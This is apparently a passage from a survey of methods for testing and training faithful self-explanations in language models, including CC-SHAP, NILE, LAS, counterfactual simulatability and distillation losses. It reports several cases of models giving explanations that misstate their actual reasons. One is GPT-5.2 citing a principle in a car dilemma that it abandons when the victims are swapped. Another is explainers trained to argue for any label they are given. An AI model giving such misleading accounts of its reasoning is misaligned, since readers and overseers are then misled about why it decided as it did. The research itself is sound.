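Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests based on a model's outputs measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, since the answer and the explanation could agree even if they came from separate parameters. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, keeps the idea of feature importance agreement but applies to each example, without masking and retraining. For each input token they estimate a Shapley value, the average change in the output's probability when that token joins different subsets of the others. They scale these values and average them over the output tokens, which gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and one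 for the explanation, C(E). The measure is then

CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P), C(E))

where DIV is the cosine distance. It equals 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and is near 0 if they are unrelated.

Parcalabescu and Frank prompted 11 language models to answer 100 e-SNLI examples and then explain the answers. On what they call a measure of self-consistency, the models' average scores ran from −0.11 to 0.18, so the words that influenced the answer had little in common with those that influenced the explanation. These scores look very different from the high association in T5, but the models had not trained on e-SNLI explanations and most were poor at the task. Their accuracy ranged from 21% to 54%, where guessing gives 33%. The most accurate model, a chat version of Mistral, also had the highest self-consistency score.

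A test can also change activations inside the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. They took pairs of questions that contained the same hint but led to different answers and explanations. They copied the activations at one layer and token from the first question into the second, and measured how far this moved the second question's answer and explanation towards those of the first. Across all the positions they tried, the two shifts correlated at 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a model trained without a term that kept its answers close to the original model's.

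The copied activations carry information from a particular question, unlike noise. If a change that shifts the answer also shifts the explanation in the matching direction, the two probably depend on some of the same internal representations. The lower correlation in the second model shows that sharing all the weights doesn't guarantee this.

A test that intervenes on the model may still overstate the link between label and explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that an intervention has a general effect as well as any effect specific to the reason under study, and that only a suitable control can separate the two. In one experiment, a model was given a hint that named a wrong answer, and a direction in its activations recorded which answer the hint named. Changing the activations along this direction affected how the model began its explanation. But a direction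 fitted in the same way to scrambled hints produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the hint said.

By this standard, robustness equivalence is weak evidence of shared reasons. Gaussian noise contains no information about any particular reason, and the test has no control to separate damage to the reasons from damage to the whole input. The correlation Guo and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, but some of it may come from positions that affect everything the model computes from the question.

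### An argument for every label

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar instead make the verdict depend on explanations that researchers can replace. They share the objection that a model that explains first has already settled on a label implicitly and passes it on through its phrasing. To avoid this, their system generates an explanation for every label before it chooses one.

Three copies of the language model GPT-2, with about 345 million parameters each, learn from e-SNLI explanations of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs respectively. Given a new pair, each one writes an argument for its own label. A fourth network, based on RoBERTa, then judges the arguments. In the simplest version it computes

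l_x = W F(p, h, t_x)

where p and h are the premise and hypothesis, t_x is the argument for label x, and W F stands for the network's score. The label with the highest score becomes the verdict, and its argument becomes the explanation. Because the same function scores all three arguments, a network that ignored them would give every label the same score.

The network could still recognise the label from an argument's template, ignore the content, and judge from the two sentences alone whether that label is correct. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the right argument had to score higher than arguments for the same label from other sentence pairs. They then tested the network by replacing each argument with a random one for the same label.

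| System | Label accuracy, test set | Correct explanations in 100 | Accuracy before and after replacing the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first, then the matching argument | 91.49% | 81.4 | not tested |
| Explain-first pipeline | 86.22% | 71.2 | not tested |
| NILE, arguments only | 88.11% | 78.0 | not tested |
| NILE without the added examples | 90.91% | 80.8 | 91.6% → 88.1% |
| NILE | 90.73% | 82.4 | 91.3% → 35.3% |

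(The counts of correct explanations are averages over five annotators. The last column uses the development set.)

Without the added examples, the network was almost as accurate when given arguments about unrelated sentences, so it had hardly used the arguments' content. Its explanations were about as good as the full system's, and neither label accuracy nor human ratings would have revealed this. A standard erasure test would have wrongly suggested that this network's verdicts followed the arguments more closely than the full system's did. When given the arguments without the sentence pair, this network was 69.4% accurate, compared with 46.1% for the full system.

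With the added examples, replacing the arguments reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. This is stronger evidence than either association test, because it shows that the explanation's content affects the verdict. With the original arguments, the system scored less than one point below the one that chose the label first. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, which none of the systems had trained on (72.91% against 79.29%).

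The network might still check only whether an argument is about the given premise and hypothesis. Normally all three arguments are, so it could then rely on their form and on its own reading of the pair, including a cue such as "outdoors". Random replacements are about other sentences, so they would reduce such a network to guessing too. A stricter test would replace an argument with a false one about the same premise and hypothesis. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their added examples do not rule out other biases. The version that receives only the arguments cannot take a cue directly from the pair, but it is less accurate, and a generator may still pass on a cue through its wording.

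*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. NILE separates them, so researchers can change the explanation and see whether the verdict changes. However, the design needs a generator for each label, which is practical for the three labels in e-SNLI but not for the thousands of different answers in CoS-E.

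## Four arrangements compared by how well explanations predict the verdict

Hase and colleagues used T5 to build and compare four ways of combining a verdict with an explanation. In one of them, a single generator receives a candidate answer with the input and can produce an explanation for any answer, whereas NILE uses a separate generator for each label. They measured how much the explanations help a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's verdict. The simulator predicts the verdict the model actually gave, not the correct label, so an explanation of a mistake can also score well.

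### Two choices, four arrangements

In the multi-task arrangements, one T5 gives the verdict and writes the explanation in separate calls, so the text of the explanation does not affect the verdict. In the serial arrangements, one T5 writes explanations, and a second T5 uses them and the input to choose the verdict. Either kind can use input-only or label-conditioned explanations.

| | Input-only explanation | Label-conditioned explanation |
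|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, one model | The model explains from the input, without its verdict | The model gives a verdict, then explains it |
| Serial, two models | The first model writes one explanation, and the second reads it with the input | The first model writes an explanation for every possible answer, and the second scores each answer with its own explanation |

Only the multi-task versions are joint models. The label-conditioned multi-task version follows Camburu and colleagues, and the serial input-only version follows CAGE, the earlier system for commonsense questions.

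The serial label-conditioned version was new. For a question with three possible answers, it writes three explanations. If s_j is the input together with the explanation for answer a_j, the second model gives answer a_i the probability

p(a_i) = p(a_i | s_i) / Σ_j p(a_j | s_j)

and training raises this probability for the correct answer. The second model also sees the question, so it could ignore the explanations, as one version of NILE largely did. Hase and colleagues did not test for this by swapping in unrelated explanations, so their results don't show how far the verdicts depended on the explanations' content.

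None of the four arrangements differed significantly in accuracy from a T5 trained on labels alone. The largest differences were drops of 0.47 points on SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, and 2.10 points on CommonsenseQA, the source of CoS-E's questions.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

The simplest score would be the share of verdicts that the simulator predicts correctly after reading the input and the explanation. But the simulator may guess the verdict from the input alone, or the explanation may state it. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is meant to account for both.

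Write x for the input, ŷ for the model's verdict and ê for its explanation. Let 1[ŷ | x, ê] equal 1 if the simulator predicts the verdict correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if it doesn't. Define 1[ŷ | x] and 1[ŷ | ê] in the same way for the input alone and the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if 1[ŷ | ê] = 1. Then

LAS_1 = average of (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the leaking explanations

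LAS_0 = average of the same difference over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = ½(LAS_0 + LAS_1)

The simulator is another T5, trained on the first model's verdicts. During training, Hase and colleagues sometimes hid the whole input or the whole explanation, so that one simulator could make all three predictions. Without this step, it relied too heavily on the explanations.

Here is an invented set of ten examples:

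| Number of examples | Explanation leaks the verdict | Simulator with input alone | Simulator with input and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | yes | wrong | right | +1 |
| 1 | no | right | right | 0 |
| 1 | no | right | wrong | −1 |

LAS_1 is 2/8 = 0.25 and LAS_0 is −1/2 = −0.5, so LAS is −0.125, or −12.5 percentage points. Yet the explanations raised the simulator's accuracy from eight out of ten to nine. The score is negative because the two non-leaking examples together count as much as the eight leaking ones. Hase and colleagues weighted the two groups equally so that the larger one would not dominate.

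### What the four arrangements scored

The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, followed by the simulator's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation. For the human explanations, the simulator predicts the label the person was explaining.

| Explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
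| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| Multi-task, input-only | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
| Multi-task, label-conditioned | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
| Serial, input-only | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Serial, label-conditioned | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |

A negative score means that, with the two groups weighted equally, the explanations misled the simulator more often than they helped it. For the multi-task input-only model, Hase and colleagues traced the low scores to the non-leaking explanations. These would include any explanation that argues for a label other than the model's verdict, because the simulator will predict the label the explanation supports. Even if such cases are rare, they can lower the score a lot, because the non-leaking group counts for half of the score.

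Label-conditioned explanations scored higher than input-only ones in both kinds of arrangement and on both datasets. We would expect this if knowing the verdict prevents mismatches, but preventing mismatches doesn't by itself make the explanations more faithful.

The two multi-task models had almost the same BLEU score on SNLI (19.54 and 19.41), although their LAS differed by 20 points.

The scores are less certain than the intervals suggest. On SNLI, the simulator predicted 99.97% of the multi-task label-conditioned model's verdicts, missing about three of 9,824. Nearly all the model's explanations leaked, so half of its score depends on the very few that did not, and the interval runs from just above zero to more than 8. On CommonsenseQA, the same model's interval includes zero.

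The intervals also exclude variation between training runs. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the multi-task input-only model scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI instead of −15.83. Both results are far outside the original interval. The serial label-conditioned model was steadier, at 4.93 and 5.14, and the order of the arrangements mostly stayed the same.

The scores also depend on the simulator. With RoBERTa in place of T5, human explanations on SNLI scored −1.09 ± 2.69, and the serial label-conditioned model, also rebuilt with RoBERTa, scored 4.74 ± 9.68. We can therefore be fairly confident that input-only explanations from a joint model help a simulator least, but whether the best arrangement reaches human level depends on the simulator.

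### Training the explanations to help a simulator

Since LAS measures whether explanations help a simulator predict a model's verdicts, Hase and colleagues also tried training a joint model to write explanations that help. They describe this as a game between two agents with a common goal. The joint model gives verdicts and explains them, the simulator tries to predict the verdicts, and both learn at the same time.

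The joint model's extra loss, averaged over the training examples, is

L_exp = −[α log p(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | ê)]

where p is the simulator's probability. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator predict the verdict when it also has the input. The second penalises explanations that allow it to do so without the input. The full loss is λ_1 L_task + λ_2 L_LM + λ_3 L_exp, which keeps the usual losses for correct labels and human-like explanations. Hase and colleagues did not reward the model for changing its verdicts to suit the simulator.

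Like the reward for bird sentences, L_exp has no usable gradient, because the explanation consists of discrete words. Hase and colleagues tried two solutions.

The first is approximate gradient descent. The model picks the most probable next word when it writes the explanation, but to compute the gradient, the training procedure treats that choice as a weighted mixture of all possible words. The weights of the mixture change smoothly with the model's weights, so the gradient exists, though it belongs to a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the text. The second solution is REINFORCE, with the reward

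r = α p(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | ê)

They set α to 0.8 in most cases, which makes the penalty for leakage a quarter as heavy as the reward for helping. Suppose an explanation only restates the verdict, and the simulator assigns the verdict a probability of 0.95 with or without the input. The reward is 0.76 − 0.19 = 0.57. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 with the input and 0.40 without it, the reward rises to 0.68. An uninformative explanation, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, gets a reward of 0.41. With these invented figures, restating the verdict is worse than giving a useful reason but better than adding nothing.

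For the multi-task label-conditioned model on CommonsenseQA, gradient training reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.58% to 75.21%. LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, but not significantly. Gradient training raised LAS in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, but only one change was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 for the multi-task input-only model on SNLI. Even that result is doubtful, because the same model scored about −5 on the two other seeds without being trained in the game.

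Training with REINFORCE was unstable. It improved the input-only models but lowered the label-conditioned model's LAS on CommonsenseQA to −9.15. Both methods made the explanations less similar to human ones, as measured by BLEU.

The game rewards communication between two networks, even if it doesn't involve reasons. For example, a model could learn to write that the second answer on the list is the right one. The simulator could use this only if it also saw the question and its answers, so the leakage penalty would have little effect. The loss on human explanations makes such a code less likely, since no annotator wrote that way. But Hase and colleagues warn that the training may widen the gap between how a model and a person interpret the same text.

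### Human readers in place of the simulator

In the LAS paper, the first three authors acted as the simulator for 600 examples. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the verdict correlated with T5's at 0.53, and their LAS values for individual examples correlated with T5's at 0.29. Most disagreements about leakage arose because the authors could recover the verdict from an explanation and T5 couldn't. This happened with 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

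The correlation is weaker for LAS because explanations often helped T5 but made no difference to people. In 159 examples, T5 needed the explanation to predict the verdict, but the human simulators needed it in only 50 of those. In most of the others, the explanation made no difference to them, for instance because they could already guess the verdict from the input. LAS is therefore somewhat related to what helps people, but a high score from T5 is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation will help a person.

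Crowd workers also rated explanations from one to five for how well they supported the answer. The best predictor of their ratings was whether the explanation leaked the answer, and the ratings did not follow LAS. Leaking explanations averaged 3.21 on SNLI and 2.58 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 3.02 and 2.44 for the others. The preference is small, but it appeared even though workers were instructed to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that models trained on human explanations may learn the leakage at the expense of other information.

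### Predicting a verdict without learning its cause

LAS still gives some credit for leakage. One CommonsenseQA question asks where John found his old water hose, which was near his car. The serial label-conditioned model explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses," which tells the reader little except the answer. The explanation scored +1 because the simulator model could predict the verdict only after the explanation had stated it. With three human simulators, the same explanation scored 0 because they could predict the verdict without it.

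Separating leaking from non-leaking explanations does not solve this, because within the leaking group LAS still compares a simulator that has the answer with one that doesn't. Suppose a model explains 1,000 verdicts only by restating them, and the simulator could have guessed 700 of them from the input alone. The leaking group's score, LAS_1, is then 30 points, although none of the explanations contains a reason.

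An explanation that gives reasons can score just as well when those reasons are wrong. The invented model always follows the cue word. A simulator that sees only the input and judges sentence pairs by their content predicts the model's verdict correctly for the 900 pairs where the cue and the content agree and wrongly for the other 100. Label-conditioned explanations such as "A boy in a tree is sitting on a branch" could correct all 100 errors without mentioning the cue.

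A faithful explanation can also score 0. T5 learns to simulate the model by training on its verdicts, so it may learn that "outdoors" goes with entailment. It could then predict every verdict from the input alone, and an explanation that cited the cue wouldn't improve its predictions. That explanation would score the same as a rationalisation that didn't make the predictions worse.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined simulatability scores by using the bare verdict as the explanation. They argue that a good measure of agreement should give the bare verdict the highest score, whatever the simulator already knows, because no text agrees better with a verdict than the verdict itself. On e-SNLI, the bare verdict raised accuracy by only 9.10 points with pretrained T5 simulators, similar to those used for LAS, but by 54.77 points with simulators of the same design that had no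 pretraining. The difference came from how well each simulator could guess the verdict without the explanation.

Chan and colleagues prefer the simulators without pretraining, but they acknowledge that with any simulator, the highest-scoring explanation contains almost no information about how the model reasons. The method also assumes that the simulator reasons much as the first model does, yet the two must differ, because a model could predict its own verdicts perfectly without an explanation. They conclude that researchers need to look beyond agreement between explanation and verdict.

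### Predicting what the model will do next

In a different test, the simulator has to predict the model's verdict on a new input. An explanation that states the model's criteria should help with this, while one that restates the original verdict is of little use. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) is based on this idea, and the later work on training LLaMA-2 for consistency used the same kind of test.

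In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. Its explanation was that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca. The original explanation is coherent and factually correct, yet it leads the reader to predict the second answer incorrectly.

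To test explanations in this way, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions. People then judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to each new question, and the researchers discarded questions with no implied answer. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer people expected. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation is more general if it applies to more varied questions.

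The researchers checked that precision could detect explanations that were obviously wrong for the model. They made the model defend the answer it had not chosen, on questions it had answered correctly. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for its ordinary ones.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether the model explained before or after answering. On another task, choosing the better of two replies, precision ranged from about 85% to 93%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people rated the explanations (about 0.02), although the raters' agreement with one another was nearly 0.4. If precision is a fair test of faithfulness, training a model to please human raters would do little to make its explanations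 more faithful.

Unlike LAS, precision doesn't compare people's predictions with the ones they would make without the explanation. If people could have guessed 75% of the model's answers anyway, a precision of 80% would be little evidence that the explanations helped.

### A positive result for today's language models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues combined new inputs with a comparison of this kind. They prompted 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to choose between two answers and explain the choice. In six of the seven datasets, each case describes a person by a list of features, from which the model predicts something such as whether a patient has heart disease. For each of these cases, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains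 dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as simulators. Each saw the original case, the model's answer and the new case, and predicted the answer to the new case with and without the model's explanation. Because the simulator knows the original answer both times, an explanation that only restates it adds nothing. With A_1 for the simulators' accuracy with explanations and A_0 for their accuracy without them, the score is

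normalised simulatability gain = (A_1 − A_0) / (1 − A_0)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, cutting their 27.5% error rate by about 35%. Explanations reduced the error rate for every model, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters.

Some of this benefit may come from correcting the simulators' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. Any sensible explanation of the original answer might do that, so the result doesn't mean that the explanations revealed a third of the models' reasons. Without explanations, one simulator predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the model had kept its answer, and the explanations reduced this to 18.2%. The two simulators that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

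Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

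The models' own explanations were more helpful than other models' explanations in every family, by a statistically significant margin. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the other models, which could not observe the original model's computations, wrote explanations that provided 88% to 95% of the gain. That share could still reflect faithful explanations, since different models may use similar criteria, but it would remain even if a model knew no more about its own reasons than another model does. The evidence for self-knowledge is the remaining difference of 2 to 4 points.

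The average also hides some serious failures. In one dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle can't explain both choices, and a reader who believed it would have predicted the second one wrongly.

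In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators were wrong even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though their definition doesn't require that the simulators would have been right without them. On the car dilemmas, explanations from several models made the simulators' predictions worse overall, with a gain of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

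Mayne and colleagues took the new cases from real data because artificial changes can produce impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. But features tend to go together in real data, so even a large gain doesn't show that an explanation cites the feature the model relied on. An explanation that cites a different feature will still help the simulator if the two usually change together. Later researchers tested the four T5 arrangements by inserting a single word and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. This comes closer to isolating a cause, but makes the inputs less natural.

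These results are also weak evidence about joint training, because Mayne and colleagues prompted general-purpose language models and did not train them to classify the cases or to imitate human explanations of them. They did test one model family, Olmo 3, at successive stages of its general training, and found that the gain rose as its developers turned it from a text predictor into an assistant.

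They suggest that a future training procedure could reward the gain. This would penalise GPT-5.2 for citing a principle that it doesn't follow when the men and women are swapped. The model could earn the reward either by admitting that the victims' sex matters or by keeping to its principle and choosing not to swerve. Only the admission would make its explanation of the original choice more faithful.

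## Losses that link label and explanation in smaller models

Hase and colleagues used a second network, the simulator, to tie a model's explanations to its verdicts, with uncertain gains. Other researchers have tried loss terms that need no simulator, mostly with T5 models small enough to train for a single task. Much of this work builds on a method designed to reduce the resources models need rather than to explain them.

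### Learning from a larger model's explanations

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, wanted small models that could match a large language model on one task. They showed PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write its reasoning and an answer for every training input. They then trained T5 on two tasks. If the input begins with the prefix "[label]", T5 has to produce the label, and if it begins with "[rationale]", T5 has to produce PaLM's explanation. The loss is

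L = L_label + λL_rationale

where each term is the usual loss on the words of the target text and λ sets the weight of the explanation. In use, the model can answer under the label prefix and skip the explanation, which saves computation.

Hsieh and colleagues compared this with training T5 to write the explanation and then the label as one sequence. The table gives label accuracy for a T5 with 220 million parameters. ANLI is a set of sentence pairs designed to be hard for inference models, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

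| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Explanation and label in one sequence | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |
| Separate prefixes | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |

Separate prefixes raised ANLI accuracy by about six points over both alternatives. On e-SNLI, the method needed an eighth of the training data to beat a model trained on all the labels without explanations. Training on explanations therefore changed how the model chose its labels, much as training on extra tasks improved Caruana's steering network.

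At run time, however, the model produces the label and the explanation in separate calls, and neither call receives the other's output. This is Hase and colleagues' multi-task, input-only arrangement, whose explanations helped their simulator least. The gain on ANLI therefore came from an arrangement with a weaker link between label and explanation than when the model writes both in one sequence, where the label can at least depend on the explanation before it.

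The training data can also cause the label and explanation to disagree. When people supplied the labels, PaLM still wrote the explanations, and it sometimes reached a different answer. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) uses the same two tasks but keeps only the explanations that led the larger model to the correct answer. This removes the conflict from the training data, but the label and explanation still come from separate calls.

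### Rewarding similarity between the outputs

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, object that this method overlooks the relation between the two tasks. They write V for the representation that the model computes under the label prefix and Z for the one it computes under the explanation prefix. They want to increase the mutual information of the two,

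I(Z; V) = E[log (p(v | z) / p(v))]

which measures how much Z reveals about V, averaged over inputs. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Their total loss is

L_total = α_1 L_prediction + α_2 L_generation + α_3 L_CE

with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two terms are those of the original method, and L_CE is new. At each position in an output, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. For each word, the training procedure keeps the highest probability it receives at any position, which leaves one list of numbers for the label and one for the explanation. L_CE is the cross-entropy between these lists. For lists a and b, that is −Σ_k a_k log b_k, which is low when the words with high values in a also have high values in b.

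The derivation that leads from mutual information to this loss has several gaps. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so Chen and colleagues replace the unknown p(v) with an approximation, q(v):

I(Z; V) = E[log (p(v | z) / q(v))] − KL(p(v) ‖ q(v)) ≤ E[log (p(v | z) / q(v))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ and is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, and they maximise it. But raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity below it. Suppose V is a fair coin toss independent of Z, so their mutual information is zero. If q gives heads a probability of 1% and tails 99%, the bound is about 1.61, although a fair coin toss can share at most 0.69 units of information with anything.

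Chen and colleagues set q equal to p, which makes the bound exact. They then assume that p(v) is uniform, treat the term containing log p(v) as a constant and drop it. That term measures how much V varies across inputs. Without it, the objective rewards only making V predictable from Z, and the easiest way to do that is to make V the same for every input, so that it carries no information. The label loss prevents a complete collapse because V still has to distinguish the labels, but the new term does not help prevent collapse.

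L_CE also compares the two lists one input at a time, so it rewards similarity and doesn't measure whether they vary together across inputs, which is what mutual information means. Chen and colleagues argue that their loss is better than a measure of similarity, because ANLI accuracy was only 42.00% when they used KL divergence instead. But for probability distributions, cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution. The extra term favours outputs that concentrate their probability on a few words, not outputs that share more information, so the difference in accuracy must have another explanation.

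The next table compares the original method with the version that adds L_CE, in that order. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4 rated samples of 50 explanations from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance. The last row gives the correlation between those ratings and whether the label was correct.

| Measure | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
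| Label accuracy | 89.51% → 89.50% | 49.58% → 51.20% | 63.29% → 63.88% | 65.50% → 68.00% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.54 → 4.35 | 11.12 → 6.94 | 11.75 → 13.65 | 11.81 → 18.92 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 3.24 → 3.03 | 3.48 → 3.42 | 3.60 → 3.70 | 2.50 → 2.30 |
| Correlation of rating and correct label | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.12 → 0.42 |

Accuracy improved on three datasets, most on SVAMP. The explanations did not improve. Three of their four ratings fell slightly, and all the changes were small compared with the spread of the ratings. The SVAMP result fits the view that L_CE rewards shared words, because an arithmetic explanation contains the numbers in the answer, while an e-SNLI explanation rarely contains the word "contradiction". But accuracy on ANLI, which uses the same three labels as e-SNLI, still rose by 1.62 points, so shared words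 can't fully explain the gains.

The correlation comes closest to measuring a link between label and explanation. It rose on SVAMP and fell on CommonsenseQA. Even a high correlation would show only that good explanations accompany correct labels, which could happen because some questions are easier than others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the explanations state the reasons for the verdicts.

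An example from Chen and colleagues shows how closely the answer and explanation can agree without the extra loss. Julia played with 16 children on Monday, 12 more than on Tuesday, and the question is how many she played with on Tuesday. The original model's explanation ended with "16 + 16 + 12 = 22", and its answer, from a separate call, was also 22. The sum is 44, so the two calls are unlikely to have reached 22 independently, and the shared weights probably carried something from one task to the other. With L_CE, the explanation gave 16 − 12 = 4 and the answer was 4. The call that produced this answer never received the explanation, although they credit the better explanation for the correct answer.

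### Linking two networks through their label predictions

An earlier system called PEGNET links classification and explanation by comparing a label prediction from each. Li, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*, used a classifier and a T5 explanation generator with separate weights, so PEGNET is not strictly a joint model. A small added layer predicts the label a second time from the generator's internal vectors. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms. Three of them train the classifier on the correct label, the generator on the human explanation, and the added layer on the correct label. The fourth penalises the KL divergence between the two label predictions.

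The networks share no weights, so the explanations can influence the classifier only through the last term. On 242 five-option Chinese medical exam questions, the classifier was 62.81% accurate with that term and 58.68% accurate without it, a difference of ten questions. Li and colleagues report that the improvements from joint training were not statistically significant.

Two medical postgraduates also compared the explanations for 50 questions, judging them on what Li and colleagues call causality, or faithfulness. They preferred PEGNET to a small WT5 in 40% of comparisons and WT5 to PEGNET in 8%, with the rest tied. But they saw only the questions, the answers and the explanations, so they assessed plausibility rather than faithfulness.

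Some explanations still did not match the classifier's choice. In one case, the classifier chose levofloxacin tablets, but the generator explained why aspirin effervescent tablets, the correct answer, can cause stomach ulcers. Such mismatches made up 18.6% of the errors that Li and colleagues examined. The generator never receives the classifier's choice, and the human explanations it is trained on all argue for the correct answer. The KL term applies to a prediction computed from the generator's internal vectors, and nothing forces the explanation's words to agree with that prediction.

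### Making the explanation depend on the label

The direct way to fix a mismatch between verdict and explanation is to give the explainer the verdict, but the explanation may still not depend on it. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) designed a loss to prevent this in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*. They wanted a joint model for tasks with only about 100 annotated examples per label. They first trained one T5 to predict labels and another to explain a given label, and used both to annotate many more inputs. They then trained a third T5, the joint model, on these annotations to write a label followed by its explanation.

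The new loss, which they call masked label regularisation, applies to the T5 that explains. The training procedure replaces the label in its input with mask tokens and measures the entropy of its predictions for each word of the explanation,

H = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely. If the explainer is choosing between two words and gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, H is about 0.06, but if it gives each 0.5, H is about 0.69. The loss is

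L = L_explanation + λL_MLR, with L_MLR = −H(e | x, label hidden)

and λ = 0.0001. It is low when the explainer predicts the human explanation well with the label and has no idea what to write without it.

Veerubhotla and colleagues then gave the joint model every possible label for each test input and counted the inputs for which all its explanations were different. They also measured, without correcting for label leakage, how much the explanations raised a simulator's accuracy in predicting the model's verdicts. The figures are for the joint model trained without the new loss, then with it. The ComVE task is to say which of two statements makes no sense. ECQA is another set of explanations for CommonsenseQA.

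| Measure | e-SNLI | ComVE | ECQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a different explanation for every label | 86.5% → 95.7% | 54.8% → 74.7% | 93.9% → 95.8% | 78.4% → 88.7% |
| Gain in the simulator's accuracy, in points | 6.01 → 4.54 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 17.96 → 18.19 | 8.23 → 7.88 |

(The paper gives the average gain without the loss as 7.62, which would make the loss an improvement, but the three figures in that row average 8.23.)

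The explanations clearly became more dependent on the label. This should reduce mismatches, since an explainer that writes the same text for every label must contradict some of them. But the count of differing explanations doesn't show that each one supports its label, because two explanations that differ by one word also count as different. The simulator results suggest little benefit on ComVE and ECQA and a loss on e-SNLI, where Veerubhotla and colleagues note that the simulator already performed well without the explanations.

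A pair of statements from ComVE, that bats can fly perfectly and that bats can ride bicycles, shows what the explainer learns. Without the new loss, the model explained that bats cannot ride bicycles, whichever statement the researchers labelled as nonsense. With the loss, it still gave that explanation for the second statement, but for the first it wrote "bats cannot fly". Veerubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation about flying is wrong, but consider the behaviour desirable in a system meant to show why it made a prediction.

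An explanation that bats can't fly would be desirable if the model had chosen the first statement because it had wrongly stored that information. But the researchers had supplied the label, so the model had no such reason to report. It had learned to argue for whatever label it received. In ordinary use, a reader who saw the first statement labelled as nonsense and an explanation about bicycles would know that something had gone wrong. After training with the new loss, the reader would see a consistent argument for a wrong verdict.

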